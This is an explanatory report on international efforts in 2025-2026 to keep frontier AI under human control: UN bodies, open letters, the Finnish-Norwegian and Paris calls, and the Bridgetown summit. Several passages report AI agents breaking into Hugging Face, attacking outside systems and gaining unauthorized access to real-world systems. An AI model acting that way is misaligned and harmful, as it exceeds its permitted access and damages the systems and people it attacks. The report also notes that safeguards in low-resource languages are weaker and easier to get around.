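In August 2025 the General Assembly set up two bodies to work on civilian AI only. The Independent International Scientific Panel assesses the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, scientists and campaigners, where the panel presents its annual report (UN Geneva, 2025). Neither body can inspect a laboratory or forbid anything. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate considered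 the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The panel's July report and its September brief on the Hugging Face breach were firmer about loss of control than the Paris or New Delhi texts. Neither made recommendations to governments, because the General Assembly had asked the panel only for evidence.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Dialogue's mandate lists human oversight as one of several subjects, along with human rights, open-source software and the gap in abilities between countries. This range lets new participants raise what matters most to them, but the Dialogue can hardly settle so many subjects in a few days a year. Rebecca Finlay, who helped lead its work on safe and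 secure AI, was more optimistic. The summary of her *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) puts AI's risks "at our front door" and the roadmap for dealing with them "already in our hands".

### Companies and their employees ask for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, in the same month as the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors.

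The employees asked for the means to slow down, a smaller request than a slowdown itself. In 2023 a government could not have checked whether laboratories were observing a pause. Better tools might let inspectors see how many chips a data centre is running and whether those chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company or country that slowed down would then know whether its rivals had done the same. The main difficulty is that inspectors can install the tools only where governments allow it, so an American effort would reveal nothing about Chinese laboratories unless China took part.

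By September, Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported him. In response, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products.

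President Trump was less worried. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reported Guterres's warning in mid-September, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) described a mainly self-regulatory agreement that Trump had several executives sign that month. On 23 September, Amodei and Altman appealed to the UN in person. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The same day, Guterres warned of a "race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026).

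In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out his plan for American legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Leading laboratories would have to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators on their premises, and the government could block a risky training run. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

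A rule requiring a 60-day wait before each new model would slow development most when development is fastest, which is when supervisors have the least time to understand a new model. A company that needs 120 days to build each model completes three in a year of 360 days, and the wait would reduce this to two. If AI systems cut the building time to 30 days, the company could complete 12 models a year without the rule but only four with it.

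A company might avoid the wait by taking smaller steps. Ten successive improvements of 5% compound to a 63% gain, though no single one makes the model look much stronger. Lawmakers would have to measure how much stronger a model has become since the last full review, using a metric that companies could not easily game.

Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had blamed Open Philanthropy for fear of AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture". This is Vance's Paris argument applied to a particular company. It is strongest against the assessments and resident evaluators, which burden small firms most, though few small firms would have to comply if the law covers only the very largest developers. The wait is harder to explain as self-protection, because it falls on whichever company has the strongest model, and a rival 60 days behind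 could use the time to catch up.

Self-interest explains the opposition no better than it explains the plan. The Brussels Times reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, and Nvidia sells chips used to train AI models. Outside the industry, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts have gone further than Amodei by calling for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). A moratorium would also delay any effects new models might have on jobs or privacy, so people with different fears can support one.

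### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, two days before Amodei and Altman spoke in New York, Støre and the Finnish leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It begins with the summer's incidents, in which AI systems had been "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The signatories then insist that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 contains much the same sentence, but the new text contains more on how to achieve this.

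The signatories say companies should accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should share reports of serious incidents. UN members should also "explore creating" an international institution to set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The signatories do not specify the thresholds. The institution could bring ministers together to decide what to do, but it would have no power to stop a company.

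The call says little about present harms such as discrimination or lost jobs. Its concession to other priorities is to ask that oversight not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and that every region have the expertise to evaluate models. This concern for fairness may have helped to bring in Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, which signed at once. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories the next day, and by late November 32 countries had signed. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

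Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026)).

### The Paris Call of November 2026

France returned to the subject 21 months after its summit had moved away from it. On 9 November 2026, Macron presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

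Outside testers would check the companies' work only "where appropriate", so a company could sign, decide that outside testing was inappropriate for its next model, and still claim to have kept its word. The text also has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The Next Web reported the main objection in its headline, "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth".

In a video message two weeks later, Macron argued for giving the promises more force by requiring companies to accept the principles before they can sell in a country's market, allAfrica reports. This could influence a company even if its own government refuses to regulate it. If a developer earns $40 billion a year, $10 billion of it in countries that insist on outside tests, it would probably rather accept the tests than lose a quarter of its revenue.

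Governments cannot use market access to control models that a company has not tried to sell. OpenAI's agents were still under evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, and one of the Anthropic models that attacked outside systems was an unreleased research model. A rule that applies only when a model is sold would have come too late in both cases. California's SB 53 covers more of this danger because it requires large developers to report on the models they use internally.

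| Text | Wording on control | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No mention of losing control | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No mention of losing control | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |
| Finnish and Norwegian call, September 2026 | Human control; mandatory tests; perhaps a new institution | 32 countries and the European Commission by late November | Not at first | Not at first |
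| Paris Call, November 2026 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; incident warnings | 18 leaders of countries by late November | Not at first | Not at first |

The United States and China both accepted the New Delhi declaration, which committed them to very little, but initially did not endorse the texts that called for checks on frontier models. The reason may be that both countries have leading AI companies to protect, while most other governments would be checking foreign companies. Four texts are too few to prove this, and the Trump administration's general dislike of international bodies may explain the US absence just as well.

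### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, separately from the summit series that began at Bletchley. The organisers left out military uses of AI and planned no negotiated agreement. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly that September, compared with three in 2017.

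Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A Finnish minister saw this as a response to the Nordic call (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is more concrete about money. It urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of specialised AI chips.

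Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, including common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. News reports differ on how much he wanted and by when. Xinhua and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) report that he urged states to develop the framework within a year, while allAfrica quotes him as calling on states to "begin discussions". Governments could begin discussions quickly, but the talks on autonomous weapons have shown how long it can take to finish them.

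Nobody has settled who would do the verifying. Guterres wants the oversight to be independent and credible, and he told the Security Council the next day that states should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", as Xinhua reports. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people came to trust because governments held the makers to account. In those industries a regulator can ground an aircraft or close a reactor. But Gill said of the proposed framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." Countries would use it as a model for their own safety systems. Without a treaty, an overseer would see only what companies and their governments chose to show it, as was already true of the British institute in 2023.

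A reporter asked Guterres and Mottley whether small states need enforceable rules as well as a voluntary framework. According to Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), a record of the event with fact checks, Guterres replied by talking about the UN climate talks, which had collapsed in Turkey the day before. He blamed the fossil fuel industry for pressuring governments. A voluntary framework is easier to agree on than a climate deal because a country that dislikes it can ignore it. Companies can ignore it too, so it gives a small state no protection against those that do.

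### A kill switch for Barbados

An interviewer asked Mottley whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and whether an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She said yes to both, and said the switch "has to be a condition of the sale".

The switch would let Barbados stop using a product. If a model that sorts customs declarations began to approve everything, officials could disconnect it without asking a company in California. But if an agent running on a server in another country attacked a bank in Bridgetown, Barbados would not be the agent's customer and would have nothing to disconnect. It would depend on the developer, or on the government of the country hosting the server, to stop the attack. The duty to pay would matter more in this case, because it would give the developer a reason to prevent such attacks,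 at least up to the amount it can afford.

Even for a product it has bought, Barbados could use the switch only if customs officers could still process declarations by hand. For Mottley's condition of sale to be useful, the country would therefore need enough trained staff to do without the product for a while.

Many countries have few such people. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and supervise AI systems cannot protect its people, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency.

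The day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel supplied some evidence for this in a brief on building capacity. It found that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99 out of 100 dangerous requests in English but only 60 in a creole. Anyone who wants help with a cyberattack will write in the creole, wherever the victim lives. Operators also have a control problem if an agent handles the language they use to tell it to stop badly. Tests in more languages would find both weaknesses, though in New Delhi such tests had looked like a retreat from safety.

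This is the best argument for treating the two agendas as one. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, go further and want "AI safety" to include AI's social, political and economic effects, with an essential role for the UN. That risks stretching the term to cover almost any spending on AI. Under that definition, a government that pays its share of Guterres's proposed fund for AI capacity, which has a target of $3 billion, can truthfully report that it has supported AI safety even if the money buys chips and school software and nobody has tested a frontier model. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit in a video message that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety" and that it should spread faster in poorer countries.

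Any limit on frontier development depends mainly on the United States and China, where most of the leading companies are. Their governments held a first round of official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and their presidents later agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and the organisers expected Chinese experts. Both countries could therefore take part in the discussion without committing to a framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade them to commit to one.
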